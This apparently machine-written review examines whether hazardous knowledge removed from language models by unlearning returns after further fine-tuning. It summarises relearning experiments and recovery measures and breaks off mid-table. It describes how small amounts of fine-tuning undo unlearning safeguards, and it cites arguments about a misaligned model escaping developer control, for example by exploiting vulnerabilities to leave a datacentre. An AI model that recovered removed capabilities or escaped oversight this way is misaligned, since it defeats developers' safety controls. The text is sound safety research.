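# Whether capabilities removed from AI research assistants return when the assistants are trained further

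## What is removed from a research assistant, and what counts as its return

Capability removal is a proposed safety measure for AI systems. A developer tries to leave a language model (a program that produces text and code by predicting what comes next) without some chosen knowledge or skill, such as how to break into computers, while keeping its other abilities. Some researchers want to apply the measure to AI research assistants, the models that write code, run experiments and read papers for scientists and engineers, so that the assistants stay useful and become less dangerous. But developers keep training their assistants. Suppose a laboratory removes an assistant's hacking skill and then trains it for six months on research code, with no hacking exercises. Whether it can hack again afterward depends on what the removal did to the model, and partly on what counts as a return.

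### Why anyone would take these skills out

The familiar reason for removing knowledge from a model is to prevent misuse. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, list cyberattacks, bioweapons and the manipulation of humans as misuses that a model's knowledge could aid. In a companion essay, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Fabien Roger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, added a second reason that matters more for research assistants. The model itself might be misaligned, meaning that it has aims its developers did not intend, and it would find it harder to escape their control if it did not know how.

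Roger proposes removing two kinds of information from the weights (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts). The first is information that is very hard to rediscover from scratch. This includes biology, especially virology, and most facts about the model's own situation, such as who runs the laboratory. The second is information a model could probably work out again with enough thinking time. This includes known classes of software vulnerability, known persuasion strategies, known jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training), and everything about what a misaligned AI could do to gain power. Roger would remove this second kind as long as somebody does at least basic monitoring of the model's written reasoning, presumably because the rediscovery would show up there. As an example of the benefit, if 90% of the vulnerabilities a model has learned are fakes planted in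 training, and it cannot tell which, then trying one to get out of a datacentre will probably get it caught.

As an exception to the list, AIs that work on cybersecurity, defences against persuasion or resistance to jailbreaks keep the knowledge they need, and AIs that do conceptual research on alignment keep their understanding of what a misaligned system might try. This is a large exception for research assistants, because a good deal of safety research requires such knowledge. An assistant that tunes training runs can do without a catalogue of exploits, but one that tests a company's monitoring software for weaknesses can't. Roger proposes keeping several variants of a model that know different things. The Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, the announcement of a test of hazardous knowledge, proposes something similar, with the unrestricted model reserved for approved users such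 as security professionals. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that in fields like cybersecurity the same information serves both attack and defence, so unlearning it could seriously damage beneficial uses.

Roger thinks skills can mostly be removed the way facts can, because a skill rests on information. Writing Python requires knowing its syntax, and writing recursive functions requires knowing certain patterns. That seems plausible for hacking, which relies heavily on known tools and known types of flaw. It is less obvious what information persuasion or strategy relies on.

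### How a model gets its skills, and three ways to keep it from having them

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, which takes weeks or months, they train the model on billions or trillions of examples of text and other content, which gives it most of its general knowledge. They then fine-tune it on a smaller, chosen dataset. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely; for mathematics and code, a program can often do the scoring. After release, developers keep fine-tuning the model to update it without repeating pretraining. This lets capabilities "accumulate across successive training rounds", which the report counts as an advantage, but continued training also raises the worry that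 removed skills will return.

A developer can intervene before pretraining by filtering dangerous material out of the data, so that the model never learns it. Roger cautions that a good enough filter may be very hard to build, since a large model can guess at what is missing, and that the developer has to get it right on the first try, because experiments on smaller models are only partly informative. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda to which more than 100 conference participants contributed, ranks curating training data among the best current methods for making models resist harmful fine-tuning, but adds that nobody yet understands which types of capability it works for.

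An easier step is to leave certain tasks out of the later training. For example, the developer might run reinforcement learning on data analysis and software engineering but include no exercises in breaking into computer systems. The model then gets no practice at hacking, but this doesn't remove what it learned about hacking during pretraining.

Unlearning changes the weights of a model that has already learned the material. It requires a forget set, the data whose influence should be removed, and usually a retain set, data on which performance should stay the same. Three methods appear repeatedly in the experiments.

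Gradient ascent is the simplest removal method. Ordinary training shows the model a passage, checks how much probability the model gave to the words that actually came next, and adjusts the weights to raise that probability. Gradient ascent reverses this adjustment on the forget set, lowering the probability in the hope of roughly undoing the learning. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, used the method on its own and found that the model's general usefulness quickly dropped to zero and its answers became gibberish. This happens because each further step changes the model's output by about as much as before, even after the model has stopped producing a passage, so the model keeps drifting from where it started.

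Zhang and colleagues' method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), lowers the probability of each answer in the forget set as gradient ascent does, but makes smaller updates as the answer becomes less likely. It multiplies the gradient ascent update for each answer by 2r^β / (1 + r^β), where r is the answer's current probability divided by its probability under the original model, and β is a setting the experimenter chooses. The multiplier starts at 1. With β at 1, it falls to about a fiftieth once an answer has a hundredth of its original probability. Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU, a benchmark built from biographies of 200 fictional authors. NPO gave reasonable results when forgetting half of the data, while earlier methods struggled to forget a tenth.

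Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the inside of the model. As a model reads, each of its layers passes a long list of numbers, its activations, to the next. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, pick one layer and draw a random direction u, which stays fixed. They then train the model to minimise a sum of two terms:

loss = ‖M(t) − c·u‖² on forget-set text + α · ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖² on retain-set text

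Here M(t) is the layer's activation for text t in the model under training, M₀(t) is the same activation in an untouched copy, c sets the size of the disturbance, and α sets the weight of the retain set. The first term pushes activations on hazardous text towards a large, meaningless value that later layers cannot easily process. The second term keeps activations on the retain set close to those in the untouched copy.

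Li and colleagues measured the effect with WMDP, a set of 3,668 four-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, on which guessing scores 25%. For Zephyr-7B, a small open model, RMU cut the biology score from 63.7% to 31.2% and the cybersecurity score from 44.0% to 28.2%. The score on a general knowledge test fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, but the model also lost knowledge of introductory virology and ordinary computer security, which RMU was not meant to remove. RMU worked better when the retain set was unrelated to the hazardous subjects, so Li and colleagues used encyclopaedia text to reduce the risk that the model would relearn the hazardous material during removal. Because RMU changes only three layers, they acknowledged that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

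### Removal and refusal

Removing a capability is supposed to differ from training a model to refuse. A model trained to refuse still has the knowledge, so a good jailbreak can extract it. The Center for AI Safety describes unlearning as removing hazardous knowledge that existing safeguards only teach a model to suppress.

A model's capability is what it can do when it tries, which is different from its willingness to try. Unwillingness can give some reassurance to developers who worry about outside misuse, but very little to those who worry about the model's own aims, because they are unsure what it is willing to do.

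Unlearning may not actually remove capabilities. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue that most unlearning methods for generative models only make certain outputs less likely, and are more like training a model to behave well than deleting anything from it. Roger reached a similar view after he and Deeb fine-tuned models on some of the removed facts and tested them on others. He wrote that current techniques are "much closer to refusal training than to information removal".

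If a model's hacking score jumps after a week of unrelated training, the model may have regained a skill, or it may have started using one it already had. A sound test of return has to elicit the model's best performance both before and after the training.

### Four routes back

The stripped assistant could come to hack in at least four ways, and a developer would have to deal with each differently.

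Unlearning may block access to a skill without removing it, and further training on almost any data may make the skill accessible again. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that training on unrelated data could almost completely restore the performance of models after RMU and another unlearning method. That data can't have taught the models hazardous biology, so the knowledge must have still been in the weights.

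The new data can also teach the model the removed capability. Six months of research code contains crash reports, patches for security holes, and scripts that talk to remote servers. A model that learns to find out why a program fails on strange input has learned a fair part of how to make a program fail on purpose. This can happen even to a model that never had the skill, including one whose developer filtered the pretraining data perfectly. Li and colleagues raise the possibility that an adversary could deliberately fine-tune a filtered model on the missing material, but a research assistant can learn the skill from ordinary research data without an adversary.

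A third possibility is that the model works the skill out from what it still knows. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy example in which a developer deletes the concept of a tiger. The model still has "cat", "big" and "striped", and it has to keep the last two because it needs them for zebras, so it can reconstruct the concept. Models can also do this from hints scattered across many training documents. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), models trained only on the outcomes of individual coin flips could state whether the coin was biased. This ability is a problem for data filtering, which removes the explicit statement but leaves the hints.

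In practice it can be hard to tell inference from hidden knowledge. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions that an unlearned model may fail to give Tom Cruise's nationality and still name the continent his country is on. In the paper's own tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one unlearning method cut accuracy by 63.5% on questions that chain facts together, but by only 27.6% on questions that require reasoning backwards from a consequence that turns out false. The model may have derived the answers it still got right from related facts, or it may have retained the deleted fact and been able to use it only when questioned indirectly.

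Finally, the assistant can regain removed knowledge from the text it is given to work with, which Shumailov and colleagues named "ununlearning". Research assistants read a lot of text, including manuals, web pages, other people's repositories and notes from their own earlier sessions. Ununlearning requires no change to the model's weights, and a test that questions the model without giving it documents will miss it. Roger concedes that removal cannot stop a model from rediscovering or reading what it lost, or from putting permitted knowledge to a forbidden use.

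### Measuring a return

The most useful single number for comparing experiments is the recovered fraction:

recovered fraction = (score after further training − score after removal) / (original score − score after removal)

A recovered fraction of zero means that further training restored none of what the removal took away, and one means that it restored all of it. The fraction can exceed one if further training leaves the model better than it was originally. For example, Zephyr scored 44.0% on cybersecurity before removal and 28.2% after. If further training brought it to 40%, it would have regained 11.8 of the 15.8 points it lost, a recovered fraction of about 0.75. When the loss is this small, the fraction is sensitive to noise. An error of two points in the last score would shift it by about 0.13.

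Papers in this field report other quantities under similar names, so their percentages can't be compared without some conversion. Deeb and Roger's headline result is that fine-tuning recovered 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning. That figure is a share of the original score and doesn't account for how far unlearning had lowered it. With the Zephyr numbers, 88% of the original accuracy would be 38.7%, a recovered fraction of only about two thirds, and a model guessing at random would already have 57% of its original accuracy. In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025), the "recovery rate" is the gain of one unlearned model divided by the gain of another, so it shows which of two methods holds up better but not how much of the capability returned in absolute terms.

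Even a properly computed recovered fraction does not separate revival from new learning. If the assistant's score rises from 28 to 40 during its months of training on research code, those 12 points could be old skill returning or new skill learned from the code. To tell them apart, researchers need a second model that never had the skill and gets exactly the same further training. If that model rises from 28 to 37, about nine of the 12 points can be attributed to new learning and the other three to revival.

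Unlearning researchers have long used a model of this kind as their ideal. Zhang and colleagues define the aim of unlearning as matching a model trained on the retain set alone, and Bogen and colleagues note that the field calls retraining from scratch its "gold standard". Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, also put such a model through the further training. They fine-tune each unlearned model on facts about some of the TOFU authors and test it on facts about others, then do the same with a control model that never saw any of those authors. They score each answer by its overlap with the correct one, and count a fact as revived if the model's score was below half of the original model's before the fine-tuning and at least half afterwards. They call the unlearned model's revival rate minus the control's "excess revival".

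Comparing an unlearned model with a retrained control can change the conclusion. *UNO* (2025) applied the same idea to models that generate images, counting how often the forgotten kind of image reappeared after 50 steps of relearning. Every unlearned model brought back more than the control did in the tests with celebrity photographs, which suggests that the models had kept some of the information, but less than the control in the tests with handwritten digits. The digit result also suggests a problem with subtracting the control's score, which assumes that both models learn new material equally fast. Unlearning may leave a model slower to learn the forgotten subject than one that never saw it, and then the difference understates how much was hidden.

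Freshly learned hacking is no safer than revived hacking, but the control helps the developer decide what to fix. If the never-taught model stays at 28 while the stripped one reaches 40, a better removal method might solve the problem. If both reach 40, no removal method will, because unlearning cannot do better than a model that never saw the material, as Shumailov and colleagues note. The developer would then have to change the research training itself, or accept the skill and guard against it in another way.

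The control also requires retraining a model from scratch, which is often impractical for large models. This is one reason experimenters like small models and invented authors, where a never-taught twin is easy to train. For hacking, somebody also has to decide what the twin should never have seen. Bogen and colleagues observe that one can leave individual documents out of a training set, but not a general pattern that a model picks up across many of them. Exploit write-ups would obviously be left out. It is harder to decide about bug reports, networking textbooks and the source code of operating systems, and a twin that had read them would already have some of the skill when it started its six months of research code.

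## Fine-tuning experiments: how quickly removed knowledge comes back

Most of the evidence on relearning comes from fine-tuning, because the experimenter can choose which text to train the model on and for how long. Researchers remove some knowledge from a small open model, train it briefly on other text and test it again. The experiments differ mainly in how closely that text resembles the removed knowledge.

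### Text that does not contain the answers

Early tests of this kind trained the unlearned model on the forget set itself. The score went back up, but the model might simply have learned the material again. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tried to rule this out by training on text that did not contain the answers to the test questions, and they called the result benign relearning.

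Hu and colleagues ran their main experiment on the hazardous subjects in WMDP. They used five methods, including gradient ascent and NPO, to unlearn the WMDP biology and cybersecurity texts from two small open models, Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B. They then picked 15 WMDP questions that the model could no longer answer, found public articles related to each, and had a GPT model write paragraphs of general background. A language-model filter removed any text that gave an answer away. They trained the unlearned models on this small collection for one or two passes. To test the models, they drew 70 WMDP questions at random and left out the answer choices, so that the model had to write its own answers, which GPT-4 scored from 1 to 10.

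After gradient ascent, relearning raised the average mark from 1.27 to 6.2, and across the methods the answers came close to their quality before unlearning. In a second version, the team did the unlearning with LoRA (low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged). The scores from this version are complete enough to calculate recovered fractions. Zephyr started at 5.92. Gradient ascent lowered its score to 1.67 and relearning raised it to 5.2, a recovered fraction of 83%. NPO lowered the score to 1 and relearning raised it to 5.08, also a recovered fraction of 83%. The recovered fraction was 85% for gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.

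These fractions probably overstate how much hazardous knowledge came back. Gradient ascent can leave a model writing broken text, which would get a low mark on any subject. A little training on clean paragraphs may teach it to write sentences again, and a judge that marks answer quality will then give it higher marks. The experiment also had no comparison with an otherwise identical model that had never been taught the hazardous knowledge.

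Hu and colleagues did run such a control in a trial with TOFU, a dataset about fictional authors. They took a copy of Phi-1.5, a very small model, that had learned the whole dataset, and used gradient ascent to make it unlearn ten of the authors. They then trained it on questions and answers that mentioned only one book by each author, and asked it for the titles of the others. An ordinary Phi-1.5 trained only on those questions and answers never produced a missing title. The unlearned model succeeded 40% of the time after 30 steps (updates of the weights, each made on a small batch of text), so some of the titles must still have been in its weights.

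With further relearning, the success rate fell to 30% after 48 steps and 20% after 60. In one example, the model gave a made-up title at 15 steps and the correct one at 30, but by 48 steps it had invented a title that began like that of the only book in its relearning text. So a long training run can bring knowledge back and then hide it again, and a developer who tests an assistant only at the end of the run could miss the recovery.

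Two experiments with Harry Potter gave similar results. In one, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the novels and on fan discussions, then made it unlearn the material by training it on altered versions of the text. They then retrained it on a book from which they had cut every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger". Asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the unlearned model answered "Emily" and the retrained one answered "Hermione Granger". After 1,600 steps instead of 400, the answer was "Dolores Umbridge". In the other experiment, the model first memorised an excerpt from one of the novels. After unlearning, some training on general facts about the three main characters was enough for it to reproduce much more of the excerpt, in some cases word for word.

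How much knowledge came back depended heavily on how much unlearning had been done. Hu and colleagues saved models at several stages of unlearning in the TOFU and Hermione trials. After a little unlearning, retraining recovered the missing name or title more than 70% of the time, but recovery became harder as unlearning continued. Developers can't keep unlearning until nothing comes back, because long runs of gradient ascent ruin the model's other capabilities.

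RMU was harder to judge because the result depended on the test. Relearning easily restored the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions about the removed material, especially if the experimenters knew which layer RMU had disturbed, but they could not get the model to complete sentences from that material.

Hu and colleagues describe this as an attack by someone with access to fine-tuning, but the procedure doesn't require bad intentions. A laboratory that updates its biology assistant on public articles would be doing much the same thing.

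### Sixteen steps

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, found that very little training is enough to bring removed knowledge back. They used eight methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 1,600 passages from the WMDP forget set, and saved each model at eight points during the removal. They then tried to recover the knowledge in 11 ways. Five searched for a prompt that would draw it out, and six altered the model itself, for example by fine-tuning. They state that the fine-tuning runs took no more than 16 steps and 128 examples, although their appendix lists some runs of 25 to 50 steps.

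The original model answered 70% of the WMDP biology questions correctly. After removal, the best model from each of the eight methods scored between 24% and 32%. Altering these models brought seven of them back to between 57% and 71%. The RMU model rose from 26% to 57%, regaining 70% of the accuracy it had lost. The representation rerouting model, which had the best balance of removal and general ability, rose from 26% to 66%, regaining 91%. The Erasure of Language Memory model regained all the accuracy it had lost.

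Prompts recovered much less knowledge. The best prompt raised the representation rerouting model's score only to 28%, so a developer who tested it with prompts alone would have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

In some runs, Che and colleagues fine-tuned for a single step on a batch of 64 examples, and for six of the eight methods this raised the score by more than 25 points. Most of that gain must have come from knowledge the model already had. The fine-tuning text consisted of biology papers, in some runs from the forget set itself, so a model could in principle have relearned the material from it, but one update on 64 passages is very unlikely to teach a model that much of a broad exam.

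The exception was Tamper Attack Resistance, or TAR, a method designed to withstand fine-tuning. Only one of nine fine-tuning runs raised a TAR model's score by more than ten points. However, the TAR models wrote too poorly to be usable as research assistants. They scored 1.2 out of 10 on a test of long answers, compared with 7.8 for the original model. Che and colleagues called TAR's robustness "unremarkable" for this reason.

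### School mathematics

Most of an assistant's further training data would be unrelated to the removed subject, so experiments with unrelated data are closer to its situation. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) fine-tuned unlearned models on between 5 and 1,000 examples from the forget set, the retain set or WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles that has very little overlap with hazardous knowledge. It used the retain set and WikiText to rule out new learning as the cause of any recovery.

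In August 2026 a researcher tested fine-tuning on data further from biology, the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. The experiment used six versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, released by other groups, from which WMDP biology had been unlearned. Three were made with RMU, NPO and gradient difference (GradDiff). A fourth used IDK-AP, which trains the model to answer that it doesn't know. The other two used ILU-RMU and NPO-ILU, which include an addition meant to keep the removal stable under later fine-tuning. The original Llama scored 73.2% on the biology questions.

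| Removal method | Biology score after removal | After training on GSM8K | Recovered fraction | General knowledge score, before and after GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1 | 69.5 | 92% | 62.5, 59.2 |
| ILU-RMU | 34.0 | 57.8 | 61% | 65.3, 59.4 |
| NPO | 26.8 | 49.3 | 48% | 54.6, 52.8 |
| IDK-AP | 35.2 | 40.4 | 14% | 47.3, 41.1 |
| GradDiff | 26.4 | 54.1 | 59% | 24.9, 54.7 |
| NPO-ILU | 27.2 | 44.3 | 37% | 54.7, 57.1 |

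School mathematics contains no virology, so the RMU result is a very clear case of revival. The model regained 41 points in biology while its general knowledge score fell by three, so it had not simply become better at exams. For comparison, the researcher gave the original Llama the same mathematics training. The RMU model's recovery is larger than the one Che and colleagues achieved by training an RMU model on biology papers, but the two RMU models were different, so this does not show that mathematics works better.

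GradDiff's 59% means much less, because that model had apparently lost the ability to answer exam questions on any subject. Before the mathematics training, it scored 24.9% on general knowledge, which is what guessing would give on four-choice questions. Training on GSM8K restored some of that ability, which may also be why the biology score rose. The two NPO models' results are doubtful too, because these models wrote incoherent text whatever the input. A score based on which of four letters a model rates most probable can rise even if the model can't write a sensible sentence. RMU, ILU-RMU and IDK-AP are the clearer cases, and their recovered fractions range from 92% down to 14%. The removal held up best in IDK-AP, but that model also had the weakest general knowledge of the three both before and after the mathematics training.

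The researcher also tried to recover the knowledge without training, by editing the unlearned model's activations. The method computes the average difference between the original and unlearned models' activations on forget-set text, then removes that direction from the unlearned model's activations as it answers questions. This recovered 57% of the lost score for RMU, 61% for ILU-RMU, 64% for NPO and 19% for IDK-AP. Removing random directions had no significant effect, and general knowledge stayed flat. For RMU, ILU-RMU and IDK-AP, training and activation editing each recovered some of the lost score.

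A related experiment tested whether unlearning works by making a model refuse to use knowledge it still has. In many chat models, a single direction in the activations controls whether the model refuses a request. The researcher could isolate such a direction cleanly in only one of the six models, ILU-RMU. Removing it cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to zero, but the biology score did not rise, and the margin of error excluded a gain of more than 1.4 points. Unlearning may leave knowledge in place, as refusal training does, but at least in this model the two work through different mechanisms.

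The researcher then read a sample of the answers that the activation edits had turned from wrong to right. The reasoning supported the answer in only 40% of these for RMU and 47% for ILU-RMU. In the rest, the explanation contradicted the chosen letter or was irrelevant to it. Even on questions the same models had answered correctly all along, only 63% and 60% of answers came with sound reasoning, so much of the poor reasoning was damage from the unlearning itself rather than a sign that the recovery was illusory. A smaller check after the GSM8K training, in which the researcher knew which model had produced each answer, found a similar pattern.

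The quality of the reasoning matters more for a research assistant than it does on a quiz. Breaking into a computer system takes a long series of correct steps, and a model that picks the right multiple-choice answer for muddled reasons will probably fail at one of them. A 92% recovery on WMDP could therefore accompany a much smaller recovery of usable skill.

### Shared topic or shared sentence form

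If some kinds of data restore removed knowledge more than others, a developer might be able to leave those kinds out of an assistant's training. Researchers disagree about which kinds restore the most.

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) argued that closeness of topic matters. Their benchmark, BLUR, has relearning texts at three distances from the removed material. For a model that has unlearned hazardous biology, the closest set is the background text from the original benign relearning experiment. The middle set covers general college biology, and the most distant is 20 paragraphs of Lorem ipsum, a meaningless filler text. Two other datasets, on Harry Potter and on 200 famous people, are arranged similarly. The score, from 0 to 1, is the share of the original model's wording that reappears in the new answer.

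After gradient ascent on the hazardous subjects, the model scored 0.12. The closest text raised this to 0.31, general biology to 0.17 and the filler to 0.15. The Harry Potter results followed the same order for all three unlearning methods. The order was less regular for the famous people. After NPO, text about car brands brought back slightly more (0.26) than text about films and celebrities (0.25). The filler lowered the score on this dataset for every method, although Hu, Kale and colleagues write that relearning helped on all the datasets.

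In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) objected to how BLUR measures relearning. BLUR trains each model for one pass through its relearning text, so models with longer texts get more updates. Scores also rise and fall during relearning, so a single measurement at the end can miss the peak. Yoon and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same number of steps for every text (9 for the hazardous subjects, 30 for Harry Potter and 4 for the famous people) and reported the best score reached during relearning. Most of the advantage of closely related text disappeared. On Harry Potter, even the filler did about as well as paragraphs about Harry.

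Another weakness in the Harry Potter part of BLUR also favours the topic explanation. The closest text is not supposed to contain any answers, but the version that Yoon and colleagues reprint gives Harry's date of birth, which one of the sample test questions asks for.

Taking the best score along the way tends to overstate how well every text works, including the useless ones, because it picks the highest of several noisy readings. The rerun seriously weakens the case for topic, but it doesn't show what matters instead. To find out, Yoon and colleagues designed a second experiment that directly compared shared topic with shared sentence form.

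They had Llama-2-7B-chat unlearn ten TOFU authors and then asked it for the authors' full names, with questions such as who was born in a certain city on a certain date. One relearning set contained other questions about the same ten authors, for instance on their awards or the genre they wrote in. The other set asked for full names in the same form of words, but about different authors. To measure how alike two sentences are in form, the team used

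similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one sentence into the other) / (length of the longer sentence)

where an edit adds, deletes or changes a single character. The sentences about different authors had an average similarity of 0.45 to the test material, and those about the same authors had 0.23.

Questions of the same form brought back more names than questions about the same authors after all three unlearning methods. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, questions of the same form revived names within a few updates, while questions about the same authors revived none however long the relearning went on. This is surprising, because many of the questions about the same authors contained the missing names. The reason may be that these questions give a name and ask for a birthplace, while the test gives a birthplace and asks for a name. A control model that had never seen the ten authors scored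 zero after training on either set, so the names must have come from the unlearned model's weights.

Yoon and colleagues explain the result by separating each answer into two parts. Most answers begin with a stock phrase, such as "The full name of the author is", followed by the name. They measured how much less probable each part became during unlearning, and found that the stock phrase's probability fell more than the name's. Because the phrase appears in so many answers, the updates concentrate on it. Any later training that contains the same phrase makes it probable again, and the model then produces the name as well. If this is right, much of the unlearning only suppressed the stock phrase.

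Based on this explanation, they had GPT-4o paraphrase the questions in the forget set before unlearning, so that the questions didn't all share the same wording. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the paraphrased set, no names came back during relearning. The models also kept more of their other abilities, because suppressing the names took fewer steps.

Earlier trials partly support this view. In a toy experiment, Hu, Fu and colleagues made a model memorise lists of first names in which "Mark" often followed "Anthony", then unlearned the pair. English text ending in "Anthony" restored "Mark" every time. Japanese text ending in the same name restored it only 9% of the time, no better than gibberish, while lists of English women's names restored it 20% of the time, so the shared word did little on its own. They also found that common unlearning methods failed to remove WMDP knowledge from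 Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and suspected this was because the forget set consisted of academic articles while the model had learned to answer questions.

But the same toy experiment also supports the idea that content matters. Relearning on "Anthony" alone for 17 steps always brought "Mark" back when the pair had appeared together seven times in the training data, and never did when it had appeared once. Yoon and colleagues' explanation of the BLUR results by sentence form is also weak. Their measure gives the three Harry Potter texts scores of 0.19, 0.18 and 0.18 for similarity to the test material. If English paragraphs about Harry and pseudo-Latin filler score nearly the same, the measure probably reflects little more than sentence length and common letters. TOFU is also an extreme case, because its questions follow a few rigid patterns, while real exploit write-ups and security manuals vary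 much more.

Both sides may have found examples of the same effect. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a theory based on how far an update on one piece of text changes the model's predictions on another. Under this theory, new text containing none of the deleted samples can still revive removed knowledge if it is more strongly coupled to answers that contain the knowledge than to answers that don't. Either a shared topic or a shared form of words could produce this coupling. Yoon and colleagues' measurements fit the theory, since the same-form questions pushed the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the removed answers would have. However, the theory covers only knowledge that a model gained through fine-tuning, such as facts about the TOFU authors, and a research assistant would have got most of its knowledge of hacking from pretraining.

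Neither explanation accounts well for the GSM8K result. School mathematics shares no topic with hazardous biology, and a worked arithmetic problem doesn't look much like a four-choice question about viruses. The removal method may explain it. Both sides in the dispute tested gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB, which all make particular answers less probable. RMU instead disturbs the activations at one layer, and almost any training that shifts the layers involved may undo the disturbance. If a model was treated with RMU, screening the research data for risky topics or phrases would probably not stop the knowledge from returning.

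### Encyclopaedia text

Fine-tuning on unrelated data doesn't always bring back so much knowledge. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) removed hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with nine methods, including RMU and several forms of NPO. They then fine-tuned the models with LoRA for three passes over WikiText. Some knowledge returned, but scores on both subjects stayed well below the original models'. This is hard to reconcile with Doshi and Stickland's nearly complete recovery of RMU models on unrelated data, and with the 92% from school mathematics.

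Che and colleagues' results also point to a milder effect. They compared how 65 unlearned models responded to each of 11 attacks. The fine-tuning runs on WikiText grouped with some of the prompt-based attacks and with pruning (deleting some of the weights), while the runs on biology papers were separate from that group.

Fine-tuning on WikiText may disturb the removal unusually little because Dang and colleagues had used it as their retain set, so the unlearned models had already been trained to behave on it as the original did. Further training on text that a model already handles well produces small updates, which leave the removal mostly in place. GSM8K was new material for the RMU model, as research code probably would be for an assistant. If this is the reason, tests on WikiText will underestimate how much training on ordinary work brings back, and developers should test with the data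 the assistant will be trained on.

Work on image models suggests the opposite, however. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) reports that one study found that training on the retain set alone restored the forgotten images for most unlearning methods, while training on data the model had never seen restored less. The language experiments also differ in their models and length of training, so the cause remains unclear. Fine-tuning one RMU model separately on WikiText and GSM8K, for the same number of steps, would test this directly and take little compute.

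Dang and colleagues also trained unlearned models on the forget set for one subject and tested them on the other. Training on cybersecurity text restored both cybersecurity and biology scores, and so did training on biology text. If a laboratory removed both subjects from its assistant, then later decided to allow some security work and retrained the assistant on cybersecurity text, its biology knowledge could also return without any training on biology.

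Unlearned models often answer a harmless question poorly if it happens to mention a removed term. Dang and colleagues reduced this problem by adding random noise to the activations on retain-set text during unlearning, but the resulting models generally regained more of the hazardous knowledge when fine-tuned on WikiText than ordinary unlearned models did. A research assistant needs to handle such harmless questions, so its developer may have to accept less durable unlearning to get a model that people want to use.

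### From quiz answers to research work

All these experiments used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the AI research assistants that leading laboratories use are far larger. It isn't obvious whether removed knowledge would return faster or slower in larger models. A large model stores the same fact in more contexts, which may make the fact harder to remove and easier to revive. But it may also need more training before its weights change enough to undo the removal.

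The tests mostly cover facts, such as an author's name or the answer to a question about a pathogen. WMDP's cybersecurity questions come closest to hacking, but they measure what a model knows about attacks. RMU also lowers scores on these questions only slightly, so any recovery is hard to measure. None of these experiments had a model attempt an attack, and none tested persuasion or strategy.

A skill might be harder to recover than a fact, because all its parts have to work again. It might also be easier, because research work uses many of those parts every day, whereas GSM8K gave the RMU model no practice in biology.

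A control model that was never taught hacking would probably improve at it too with further training, unlike the controls in the trials with invented authors. *When Forgotten Facts Return* reports that a model of a knowledge graph (a large collection of linked facts), retrained without the deleted facts, recovered some of them after further training. Hacking has at least as many links to permitted knowledge as those facts did.

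The further training in these experiments was also unlike research work. The models learned to predict fixed text, often for fewer than a hundred steps, and the closest any of them came to a research task was solving school mathematics problems. Months of training on code and experiments would change the weights much more, which could bring back more of the removed skill or eventually overwrite it, as happened with the book titles. None of these teams removed a skill from a model, trained the model on research tasks, and then tested whether the skill had returned.

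## Tests and theories of whether knowledge was deleted or only hidden

Almost any later training may bring back hidden knowledge, whereas deleted knowledge can return only through training data that contain it, which a laboratory can at least look for, or through reasoning from what the model still knows. To predict how training on six months of research code will affect an assistant whose capabilities were removed, a developer therefore needs a way to tell whether the knowledge was hidden or deleted.

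### Deeb and Roger's test

Deeb and Roger begin with a strict definition of removal. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. Now imagine a second world in which the other year is correct, and in which a developer trains a model and unlearns the fact in the same way. If unlearning really removes the information, the final weights will not differ predictably between the two worlds. In symbols,

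I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where Y is the correct answer, θ stands for the weights after training, U(θ) for the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity helps to predict another.

Deeb and Roger estimate this with an experiment:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that give no help in guessing one another.
2. Divide them into five groups of 157.
3. Unlearn all five groups.
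4. Retrain the unlearned model on four of the groups, 628 facts in all.
5. Test it on the fifth.

The retraining can undo a general habit of withholding answers, but it can't teach the facts in the fifth group, because they don't follow from the others. If the model then answers questions about the fifth group better than it would by guessing, the knowledge must still have been in its weights. The experimenter can also train for much longer than in most relearning experiments without leaking the answers.

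The test mainly used Llama 3 8B, with three removal methods: gradient difference, RMU, and training on sentences that state each of the wrong answers to a question. Unlearning used plain sentences about the facts, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions. Each method's strength was set so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%.

| Dataset | Facts | Where the model learned them | Accuracy after retraining, as a share of the original model's |
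|---|---|---|---|
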